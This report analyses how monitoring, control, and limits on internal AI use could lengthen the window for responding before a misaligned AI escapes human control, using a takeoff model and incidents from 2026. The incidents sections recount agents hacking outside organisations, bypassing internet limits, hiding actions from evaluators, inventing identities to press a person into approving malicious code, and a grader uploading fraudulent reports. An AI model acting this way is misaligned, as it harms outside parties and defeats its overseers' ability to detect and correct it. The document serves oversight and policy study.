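# Measures that buy time to respond before a misaligned AI escapes human control

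## What is the window for response, and how long is it without further measures?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A developer who catches this in a weak model can retrain the model or switch it off. Some AI safety researchers worry that a misaligned system could later become capable enough to prevent correction, perhaps by copying itself to computers its developer does not control or by quietly sabotaging the research that would expose it. People could then lose control of the system for good. Companies, researchers and policy groups have proposed measures meant to give people more months to notice the problem and deal with it before that happens, though none would make a misaligned system safe. These include closer monitoring of models, limits on how a developer uses new models in-house, restrictions on computing power, slower development,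 protection against theft, and agreements between countries.

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so an AI whose weights leave the developer's machines may keep running where the developer cannot stop it. Developers also use their own models inside the company, often before any public release, which is called internal deployment. They divide their chips between serving customers and research. The research share, called research compute, runs experiments, trains new models and powers AI researchers. The most capable systems in the world at any moment are therefore likely to be running inside a company, on research compute, where outsiders see the least of them.

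### The window and the usable window

The window is the time from the first clear danger sign to the point after which humans can no longer regain control. People cannot use all of it. They have to notice the sign, agree on what it means and put a response into effect, and the AI may keep improving throughout. The remainder is the usable window:

usable window = window − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

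If the three delays together exceed the window, the response comes too late, however well chosen it is.

A recent case illustrates how long it can take for outsiders to investigate a change in AI development and publish their findings, though it concerns the speed of AI progress and not misalignment. Around October 2025, the test scores of models built by Anthropic, a leading AI developer, began to climb about twice as fast as before. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The outside investigation thus began about ten months after the speedup, and the public could read the results after about thirteen. By then, Anthropic had made roughly as much progress as would have taken two years at the old rate.

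Some of this delay is hard to avoid, because a change in a trend shows only after enough new data points have accumulated. Internal deployment added to the delay, since the models behind the speed-up were unreleased. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at the public models could still have argued that the rate of progress had not changed. But Anthropic had already estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for a model released about six weeks before METR's report.

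Deciding whether a threshold had been crossed also took time. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's best estimate in November was a speed-up of about two times, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, which put the threshold near the middle of that range. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought Anthropic had crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and he promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development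 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). More than a year after the change began, it was still unsettled whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold and the safeguards were due. A sign of misalignment could be noticed faster than this if it were a single flagrant incident, or more slowly, since a misaligned system may have reasons to hide it.

Measures can lengthen the window in three ways. The first is to detect the warning sign earlier, so that the window opens sooner, by monitoring internal models or giving auditors access to a company's systems. The second is to slow AI's progress toward the capability it would need to escape, by pausing development or cutting the research compute that drives that progress. The third is to make escape require more capability. If a developer tightens security, restricts what its models can reach and maintains working shutdown arrangements, a model would have to be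 considerably stronger to escape.

Preparation should be counted separately because it reduces the time lost from the window without changing the window's length. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, argues that the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no setup time. It adds that preparation would make such an order more effective and less costly, and recommends trial runs for that reason.

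### Why AI that does AI research could shorten the window

Developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI. If a model takes over much of the coding and experiments, its successor arrives sooner, does even more of the work, and so speeds up the model after it. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and its extreme form an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez concludes that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next one.

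Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced models today, whereas a developer can copy an AI researcher as often as its chips allow. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) summarises a paper by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper suggests that fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and that years of progress might then fit into months or less. It treats an intelligence explosion as uncertain and lists hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns among the things that could prevent it. Estimates of the possible speed-up vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews with AI researchers that yielded a factor of two to 20, as well as a possibility raised by Tom Davidson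 of the research group Forethought, a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within one year.

Faster AI progress brings forward the capability needed to escape, but a company board or a legislature still takes about as many weeks to decide, so each week of deliberation takes up more of the window. An AI that helps train its successor may also be able to align that successor to itself instead of to its developers, in which case the danger sign might never become clear. The AI Futures Project wants to postpone this possibility by keeping the newest models out of AI research.

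People disagree about how far along this process is. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Human researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants. The report also includes informal polls in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take the 80 percent estimate largely on trust.

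### An 18-month takeoff period, and the path Gan builds on it

The period of greatest concern is the takeoff period, which forecasters mark with capability milestones. In the AI Futures Project's terms, it begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a practical test for this milestone, which is whether a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The period ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

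The AI Futures Project uses 18 months as the length of the window at full speed, meaning without regulation or a deliberate slowdown. After saying that it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed, the group introduces the figure "for the sake of example" to illustrate a proposal, and attributes it to imagined risk assessors. Other work has nonetheless used the figure as an input, above all a series of papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University.

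Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes how capability might rise during those 18 months. Capability is an index F that equals 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and t counts the months since the Automated Coder. The speed of progress is the product of two factors. The first is how productive research is with a model of capability F, which Gan lets grow as 10^F, so that research at the end of the period is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. The second is research capacity. Compute doubles every six months, but progress rises only with the square root of compute (four times the chips give twice the speed), so research capacity doubles every twelve months and grows as 2^(t/12). The two factors together give

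dF/dt = constant × 10^F × 2^(t/12)

Moving the F terms to one side, integrating from the start, and choosing the constant so that F reaches 1 in month 18 yields

1 − 10^(−F) = 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)

where 0.492 is simply 0.9 divided by (2^1.5 − 1). Putting F = 0.5 into the left side gives 0.684, and solving for t gives 15.1 months. Half of the capability range therefore takes about fifteen months and the other half about three. The same calculation for each quarter of the range shows how steep the end is.

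| Capability F | Month reached | Months taken by this quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.50 | 15.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 18.0 | 1.0 |

On such a path, a late start leaves little time to respond. Suppose a danger sign appears at the Automated Coder and takes thirteen months to reach the public, as the acceleration at Anthropic did. Capability would then be only about 0.35 and little would seem to have changed, but only five months would remain to decide and act. Better security can lengthen the window by raising the capability an AI needs to escape, but it adds less time when that requirement is already high. In the table, at full speed, raising the requirement from 0.25 to 0.5 adds four months, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds one.

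None of the inputs was measured from a takeoff. The 18 months are the AI Futures Project's example. The six-month doubling of compute, the square-root relation and the tenfold gain in research speed are Gan's illustrative assumptions, and Gan fits the remaining constant to the 18 months. The doubling time is close to that of training compute since the early 2010s. Halfway along the index is the level at which a model makes research about 3.2 times as fast as it was with the Automated Coder, assuming the tenfold gain accrues evenly along the scale. It does not mean that the model is half as dangerous or half as clever.

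Takeoff still ends steeply when the whole period is longer. Gan also runs his scenario with 36 months instead of 18. If the rest of the formula stays the same, the halfway point falls near month 32, and the second half takes about four months. Doubling the takeoff period adds a little over one month to the second half, because nearly all the extra time goes to the slow beginning.

Forecasts of when the takeoff period might start have changed considerably. At the end of 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had. In the first quarter of 2026, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shifted again after METR's report, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Its forecasters now expect an AI that can take over AI research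 to arrive in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, wrote that he feared humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. These are personal judgments, and they have moved by several years in both directions within about twelve months, which is a reason not to rely on any single date.

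These forecasts are also toward the alarmed end of opinion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even within the AI safety community, most people still think the extreme risks are a few years away, not months. The blogger who relayed the new forecasts puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

### The case for a slower takeoff

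Economists have tried to work out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for progress to accelerate on its own. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate two effects. Past discoveries can make further ones easier or, more commonly, harder to find. And better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps to find still better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. Let a be the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to past ones, b their elasticity with respect to AI capability, and c the elasticity of AI capability with respect to the quality of algorithms. Progress in algorithms accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

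a + b × c > 1

Below 1, the rate of progress falls over time unless someone keeps adding people or chips. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1, so runaway progress depends on the part that works through AI capability.

Cunningham and his co-authors express the condition in units of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI test results. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point gain in capability would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents came into use, which is too low. They call the calculation rough, and they see ample evidence that the productivity gain per point has been rising.

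The futurist Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* reached a more reassuring conclusion in September 2026, estimating that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to reach the threshold. Both calculations put the present loop below the threshold, but a gap of less than a factor of two could close within a few model generations if the trend continues, while a gap of five to ten would leave much more time to respond. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out Naam's reasons. He argues that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability should add less speed than the last, and that the rate of progress showed no acceleration yet. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reason similarly, accepting that progress has sped up but finding that each unit of it has cost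 more than before.

METR's November report weakens the last of Naam's grounds, at least for one company, but doesn't refute the others. The index behind METR's figure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Naam has since expanded on his point about realistic work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published comparably detailed figures. The evidence for acceleration therefore comes mostly from one company, and the evidence against it mostly from two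 others, OpenAI and Google.

Another objection is that limited compute could end the acceleration. AI researchers are easy to copy, but their ideas about how to train models usually have to be tested in experiments, which use compute. If capable AI and experimental compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, then a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait to use the same machines. In the formula above, b would fall as capability rose, and the acceleration would gradually stop. Cunningham and colleagues list similar bottlenecks in the chips that run the AI researchers, training compute, good data, and human judgment where AI lacks research taste. They also point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital may limit that growth.

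Gan's path has no such bottleneck because it assumes that a better model speeds up research by the same factor however few chips there are. To test how much this assumption matters, we can keep his starting speed and growth in compute but remove the tenfold gain in research speed, so that models beyond the Automated Coder bring no further acceleration. The takeoff period then lasts about 30 months instead of 18, and its second half about nine months instead of three. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, describes another constraint on speed, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Its mathematical analysis also finds that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, though growth can be faster than exponential without running away.

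Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, said in a July note (METR 2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. METR's investigators at Anthropic saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the following twelve months, but they had changed their minds several times during the work and had no confidence in that conclusion. Even without self-sustaining acceleration, steady growth in compute and staff could make AI capable of escaping. This would happen later, so a year's delay in noticing would use up a smaller share of the window.

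### Why the point of no return is hard to date

A takeoff period only approximates the window, because its last milestone describes what an AI can do at cognitive work, and humans won't necessarily lose control at that level. An AI could escape earlier if security were poor, or still be under control at the last milestone if safeguards were good. The start of the window is also uncertain. Autonomous AI agents caused several hacking incidents in 2026, and whether any of them counts as the first clear sign depends on how much evidence a person requires.

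In a footnote to its proposals, the AI Futures Project says that an AI takeover would probably consist of many steps, each giving the AI a little more power, so any point chosen as the closing of the window is partly arbitrary. Late thresholds, such as the death of more than a billion people, are easy to recognise, but governments may have lost the ability to intervene long before then. The group prefers earlier thresholds, which are closer to the moment that ability is lost. Examples are the point at which a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, or at which the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies. The group concedes that these thresholds are still somewhat vague and may be harder to agree on. A company whose executives have never tried to switch off a data centre against resistance cannot easily know whether they still could.

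People also use "losing control" to mean different things. When Lifland wrote about humanity losing control within months, readers asked what he meant. An OpenAI employee, quoted by thezvi, observed that some people use the phrase for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. Those events could be years apart, so a forecast of losing control cannot mark the end of the response window unless the forecaster specifies which one.

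Gan avoids the problem by replacing the single date with a monthly probability of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control. In each month of the takeoff period, this probability depends on the models' capability, the speed of advance and the amount of safety research already done. He assumes that at full speed, three quarters of the cumulative danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, which is the last three months. The window therefore has no fixed length. A response in month 14 is more likely to be in time than one in month 17, but neither is guaranteed to be.

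People may be late to recognize even the milestones that are easier to define. The AI Futures Project warns against waiting for the Automated Coder before slowing down, partly because more dangerous milestones may have passed by the time people agree that this one has. For planning, it is safer to end the window at an early threshold, because a window that ends at a late one includes months when people can see what is happening but can no longer respond.

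## How much time do monitoring and control measures buy?

Developers use monitoring and control measures to keep a model from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Monitoring means that staff or other AI systems watch what the model does and, where possible, read the reasoning it writes down. Control means limiting what the model could do if it tried. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. Affordances are the things a system can reach and act on, such as an internet connection, and permissions are what it may do with them. A developer also needs a quick way to stop a model and a person with the authority to use it.

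Each day sooner that monitoring reveals a danger sign gives people one more day to decide and act. Tighter control lets a developer safely use somewhat stronger models. How much time this adds depends on how fast AI is improving at that point.

### Converting a safety margin into months

Gan's 18-month path, with its capability index F from 0 to 1, gives a rough conversion. Suppose a developer could safely manage models up to some level of F, and better safeguards raise that level by 0.1. The gain is the time AI takes to cross this tenth of the index. Solving the equation of the path for time gives the month in which AI reaches a given F:

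t = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 10^(−F)) / 0.492)

For F = 0.1, (1 − 10^(−0.1)) / 0.492 = 0.418, and 12 × log₂(1.418) = 6.0 months. If existing safeguards are just good enough for the Automated Coder, a margin of 0.1 gives about six months. The same margin gives 0.9 months, or four weeks, between F = 0.5 (month 15.1) and F = 0.6 (month 16.0), and 0.3 months, or ten days, between F = 0.9 (month 17.7) and F = 1 (month 18.0).

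These results depend on the assumed shape of the path. The table repeats the calculation for the 36-month takeoff and for the 30-month version in which better models bring no further speed-up.

| Level of F that was safely manageable before | Months gained, 18-month takeoff | Months gained, 36-month takeoff | Months gained, no further speed-up from better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 6.6 |
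| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

A margin near the end of the takeoff period buys at most six weeks in all three versions. A margin at the beginning buys at least six months, but that figure nearly triples when the takeoff period doubles, so no particular number is a sound basis for planning.

All of these estimates in months come from a model with an illustrative index. A step of 0.1 on the index corresponds to an AI model that makes research about 26 percent faster for the same compute. The conversion to months depends on how many points a new alarm or a stricter access rule is worth, which no one can yet measure.

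The calculation still shows that improvements are most valuable where safeguards are weakest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the path to levels below the Automated Coder to place a rival that is six months behind. On the extended path, AI takes almost thirteen months to cross the last tenth before the Automated Coder. Safeguards that fail before that milestone, with models not much stronger than today's, would therefore be the most valuable to repair.

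A developer can also unknowingly lose all the time gained from better safeguards. If the safeguards seem to work, it is tempting to give models more access, and each increase in access lowers the capability a model would need to do serious damage. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into higher-stakes work with broader access and permissions.

### How long companies took to notice the incidents of 2026

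Evidence on detection comes from real events. During 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, repeatedly went beyond the limits their developers had set, mostly during training or testing. The best documented case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on that attack, the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). The entry for 20 September comes from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). "By" marks the latest possible date, based on when the company or someone else disclosed the incident.

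| Incident and developer | Event | Detection | Attribution | Response | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations hacked during tests (Anthropic) | from April | by 30 July | by 30 July | organisations contacted | 30 July |
| Canadian archive website (suspected: OpenAI) | 28 May and 9 June | by 28 September, by outside researchers | not certain | government told on 28 September | 28 September |
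| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | by 10 September | by 10 September | government told on 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | September | tighter internet controls | by 16 October |
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | by 16 July, by Hugging Face; 19 July, by OpenAI | 20 July | evaluation blocked on 20 July, model shut down by 25 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
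| False tip on a police website (Anthropic) | 18 July | by 9 October | by 9 October | changes to training | 9 October |
| Agent bypassed internet limits in a training run (OpenAI) | 20 September | by 25 September | by 25 September | training run stopped | by 25 September |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, but at least 67 days to discover the cryptocurrency payment and 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal. Google confirmed in September that one of its models had hacked three companies in May. By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later.

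Delays of this length would matter a great deal during takeoff. On Gan's 18-month path, capability would rise from 0.5 to about 0.8 during a 67-day delay that began at the midpoint. AI would cross the last tenth of the index in little more than the nine days that passed between the attack on Hugging Face and its attribution. Cutting a 67-day delay to one day would add more than two months to the usable window, while a safety margin of 0.1 at the midpoint would add four weeks. Late in takeoff, faster detection may therefore be worth more than slightly stronger control, but it can't save more time than the delay it removes.

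Outsiders brought several of the cases to light. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and ended it two days later without knowing who was responsible (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). Google disclosed its incidents after The Wall Street Journal inquired. In September, outside researchers found some 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI then admitted it had not made the episode public (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Later that month, the research lab Transluce described further attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, and Nolan (2026) wrote in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that the agents might have been active until a few weeks before.

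Disclosure also depended on what a company thought worth reporting. OpenAI had regarded the wiki posts as similar to misbehaviour it had already made public. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment found during training or testing. A government that relies on such reports can lose weeks of response time after the developer learns of a problem.

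The most recent incidents surfaced much sooner. OpenAI disclosed the training run of 20 September within five days. It took up to ten days to disclose an incident of 6 October, in which a model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. Detection may have improved, since OpenAI has extended its monitoring, but the latest delays would look short even if it had not. A list published in mid-October can include an October incident only if someone found it within days, and any that take months to find will appear on later lists.

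### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack shows that detection was only part of the problem. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through a shared software service and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

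A second alarm followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the service offline. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it down, repaired it and closed the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents had internet access again the next day, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

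OpenAI thus had its first sign 46 days before the attack and an alarm from its own security tool 14 days before it. The time to decide accounted for most of the loss in the usable window. Once OpenAI understood on 20 July what had happened, it blocked the test the same day, but complete containment took longer. The company stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

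OpenAI has since estimated that the system that now reads its models' written reasoning, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alarm that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, eight days after the breach, so the system would have gained about nine days. This is one of the few figures from a developer for time gained through monitoring, but OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew how the attack had unfolded. An alert on 10 July would have helped only if staff had reacted differently than they did on 27 June.

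OpenAI has changed its rules with that in mind. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. If the teams on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI is also working on a way to halt tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. The AI Futures Project similarly recommends that every company put a named person in charge of responding to evidence of misalignment, with the power to withdraw internal models.

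Whether staff keep following such rules depends on how many alerts turn out to be harmless. In September, Mills's *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI is going through about 50 petabytes of data to reconstruct what its agents did on outside systems and expects to need months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. With that much to sort, staff who must pause work at every unresolved alert may come under pressure to make the monitors less sensitive, and the weeks gained could be lost.

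California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that all large developers face such risks, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The company does concede in its own report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

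### Why an AI that hides its actions could take longer to catch

The agents in these incidents were mostly trying to complete a task, and many left plain records. In the cryptocurrency case, the model wrote that it was unsure whether it had permission, then gave its reasons for going ahead. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had earlier caused an outage that engineers could hardly overlook. Industry critics quoted by the Associated Press blame many of the incidents on lax security at the companies. Most of the incidents would count as what Stix and colleagues call deviations, the mildest of three degrees of lost control, in which the harm is relatively easy to contain.

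An AI that wanted to escape human control would have reasons to avoid leaving such traces, so the delays of 2026 are a poor guide to how long people would need to find it. Some of the recent cases already involved deception. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* recounts that in one of the June incidents, the model did not tell its evaluators what it had done. Anthropic disclosed in October that its model Mythos 5 had invented identities during a test to press a real person into approving malicious code. Both cases show that a model's own account of its work is weak evidence, though neither shows a long-term plan to evade oversight.

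The known delays also come only from incidents that somebody caught. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection based mostly on public reports, warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. An AI that hid its actions perfectly would not be counted, so the average delay in the table can't serve as an estimate for a concealed danger sign. The average could also be too pessimistic for careless misbehaviour of the kind seen so far, because before July OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding work and paid less attention to the research environments where the attack began.

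Developers can use other models for some of the monitoring, but those models have made mistakes too. When an OpenAI model bypassed access controls to download 24 years of hospital data from a government website, the automated grader of its work did not consistently flag the behaviour. Forlini also cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that graders had rewarded undetected cheating in earlier training, which would make further cheating more likely. If he is right, weak monitoring not only leaves people less time to respond but also reinforces the behaviour they need to catch.

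Outside researchers could provide an independent check. Inc. Russia describes a pilot programme in which OpenAI gives four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for sabotage, including attempts by models to conceal what they do. But it can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons. The public would still depend on OpenAI to report any danger sign outside the agreed periods.

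### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Many researchers doubt that monitoring can keep pace with more capable models, and some evidence from OpenAI supports their view. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the notes in ordinary language that a model writes while it works through a problem. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much these notes can reveal about possible misbehaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026.

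This weakens the nine-day estimate, because OpenAI's claim concerns an attack led by a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. With Astra, the same monitors might give a later warning, or none. A developer that relied on readable reasoning could also find that it can safely manage less capability than it thought. On Gan's path, losing half the value of a safeguard worth 0.1 at the midpoint would reduce the gain from four weeks to two.

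Developers can monitor a model's actions as well as its chain of thought. The alarms of 27 June and 19 July came from a security tool that watched activity on the company's computers. Such tools work whether or not a model's reasoning is legible, and a model must act on some computer to do harm. But they too could become less effective if stronger models learn to make harmful activity look like ordinary work. Nobody knows how quickly this might happen, so nobody can yet estimate how fast the number of months calculated above would fall.

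Developers can slow the decline. The AI Futures Project suggests that they avoid training methods that penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, since a model might learn to leave out the incriminating parts, and that they forbid long stretches of reasoning that people cannot interpret. Such designs may be less efficient, and a company that adopts them when its competitors do not could fall behind. The group therefore wants regulators to rely on safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a company can operate its models at an acceptable risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it. A company whose newest model was harder to monitor would have to add other safeguards or stop using the model until it had them.

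## How much time do limits on internal use of new models buy?

Internal deployment reduces the time to respond in two ways. It speeds up research on the next model, and it puts a new model close to the training code and the weights when only the company's staff could notice a problem. The policy think tank IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between internal and public models, leaving outsiders to judge the danger from increasingly outdated systems. IFP also thinks loss of control might become even more likely if a company put a model inclined to harmful actions in full charge of developing the next one.

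### Bans, permissions and withdrawal

The strictest limit is to keep AI out of AI research altogether. METR's figures for Anthropic allow a rough estimate of how much this would slow the company today. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier speed and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI it would progress at about 1.2 times the earlier speed, and what now takes a year would take about 20 months. The 80 percent is a guess, and METR's plausible range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, gives a range of 15 to 26 months.

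The AI Futures Project treats a full ban as the extreme case. A milder version sets a capability cap and bars only models above it from use in research. With the cap at the Automated Coder, better models would bring no further speed-up, and Gan's 18-month takeoff would last 12 months longer, the 30 months calculated earlier. The group thinks one country acting alone could keep such a cap constant only if it were fairly high.

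Narrower permissions let the model keep working but remove, for example, its internet access or its permission to change training code. Research continues at nearly the same speed, so the time gained comes mostly from making escape harder. The safeguards also slow research slightly because they use chips themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. Even if that overhead applied to all research compute, an 18-month takeoff on Gan's path would lengthen by only about one month.

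A company can also withdraw a model it has come to suspect. The AI Futures Project imagines staff catching a model trying to align its successor to itself. The group writes that slowing down would probably help, but that the company needs to take the model out of use until good safeguards are in place. Research meanwhile falls back on an older model. At the midpoint of Gan's path, research with a model three months older is about 63 percent as fast, so a month's withdrawal would set the company back by roughly eleven days. This delay is a side effect. The main benefit is that the suspected model loses its access at once, provided the company also finds closely related models, which took OpenAI four more days in July.

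### How a nine-month lag slows research

A research-model lag applies to every new model, even if no one suspects it of being misaligned. In the AI Futures Project's version, a company may use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Nine months is the group's best guess.

Suppose the rule takes effect when a company finishes its Automated Coder. The company may sell that model to customers at once, but its researchers must go on using the model from nine months before. On Gan's path this makes research about 83 percent as fast as it would otherwise be. The Automated Coder may join the research in month 9, and by then the company has a better model that it must keep waiting in turn. In the growth formula only one term changes. Research speed depends on the capability F of nine months ago instead of today's:

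dF/dt = constant × 10^F(t − 9) × 2^(t/12)

Gan reports that a much longer lag of 21 months delays progress by twelve months, the most his scenario allows. Solving his equation numerically for a nine-month lag moves the end of the takeoff period from month 18 to about month 25.6, a delay of 7.6 months.

| Capability F of the newest model | Month reached at full speed | Month reached with the lag | Delay in months | F of the model allowed to do research |
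|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 23.1 | 6.1 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 18.0 | 25.6 | 7.6 | 0.36 |

The last column shows that the rule slows a company's research more when progress is fast. A nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one while progress is slow, but falls well behind it once progress is fast. At F = 0.25 the permitted model makes research about 64 percent as fast as the newest model would, and at F = 1 only 23 percent. The second half of the index therefore takes about six months instead of three, which would double the time to respond to a danger sign that appeared at the midpoint.

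The AI Futures Project's own modelling points the same way. The group projects that progress under the lag would be faster than under its proposed compute floors at low capability levels, and slower at high ones. It adds that people who doubt AI will speed up AI research much have little reason to oppose the rule, because on their view it would hardly slow anything. Gan's equations support this in the extreme case where better models bring no speed-up at all. It would then make no difference which model did the research, so the lag would gain no time. With a 36-month takeoff, the lag gains a little over seven months, almost the same as with an 18-month one, but this lengthens the takeoff by only a fifth instead of two fifths.

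Lengthening the lag brings diminishing returns. Extending it from nine months to 21 adds only about four and a half months of delay, because compute keeps doubling every six months whichever model does the research. All these figures depend on the assumptions of Gan's path, especially the tenfold gain in research speed, and on the company obeying the rule.

### How the lag delays interference with the next model

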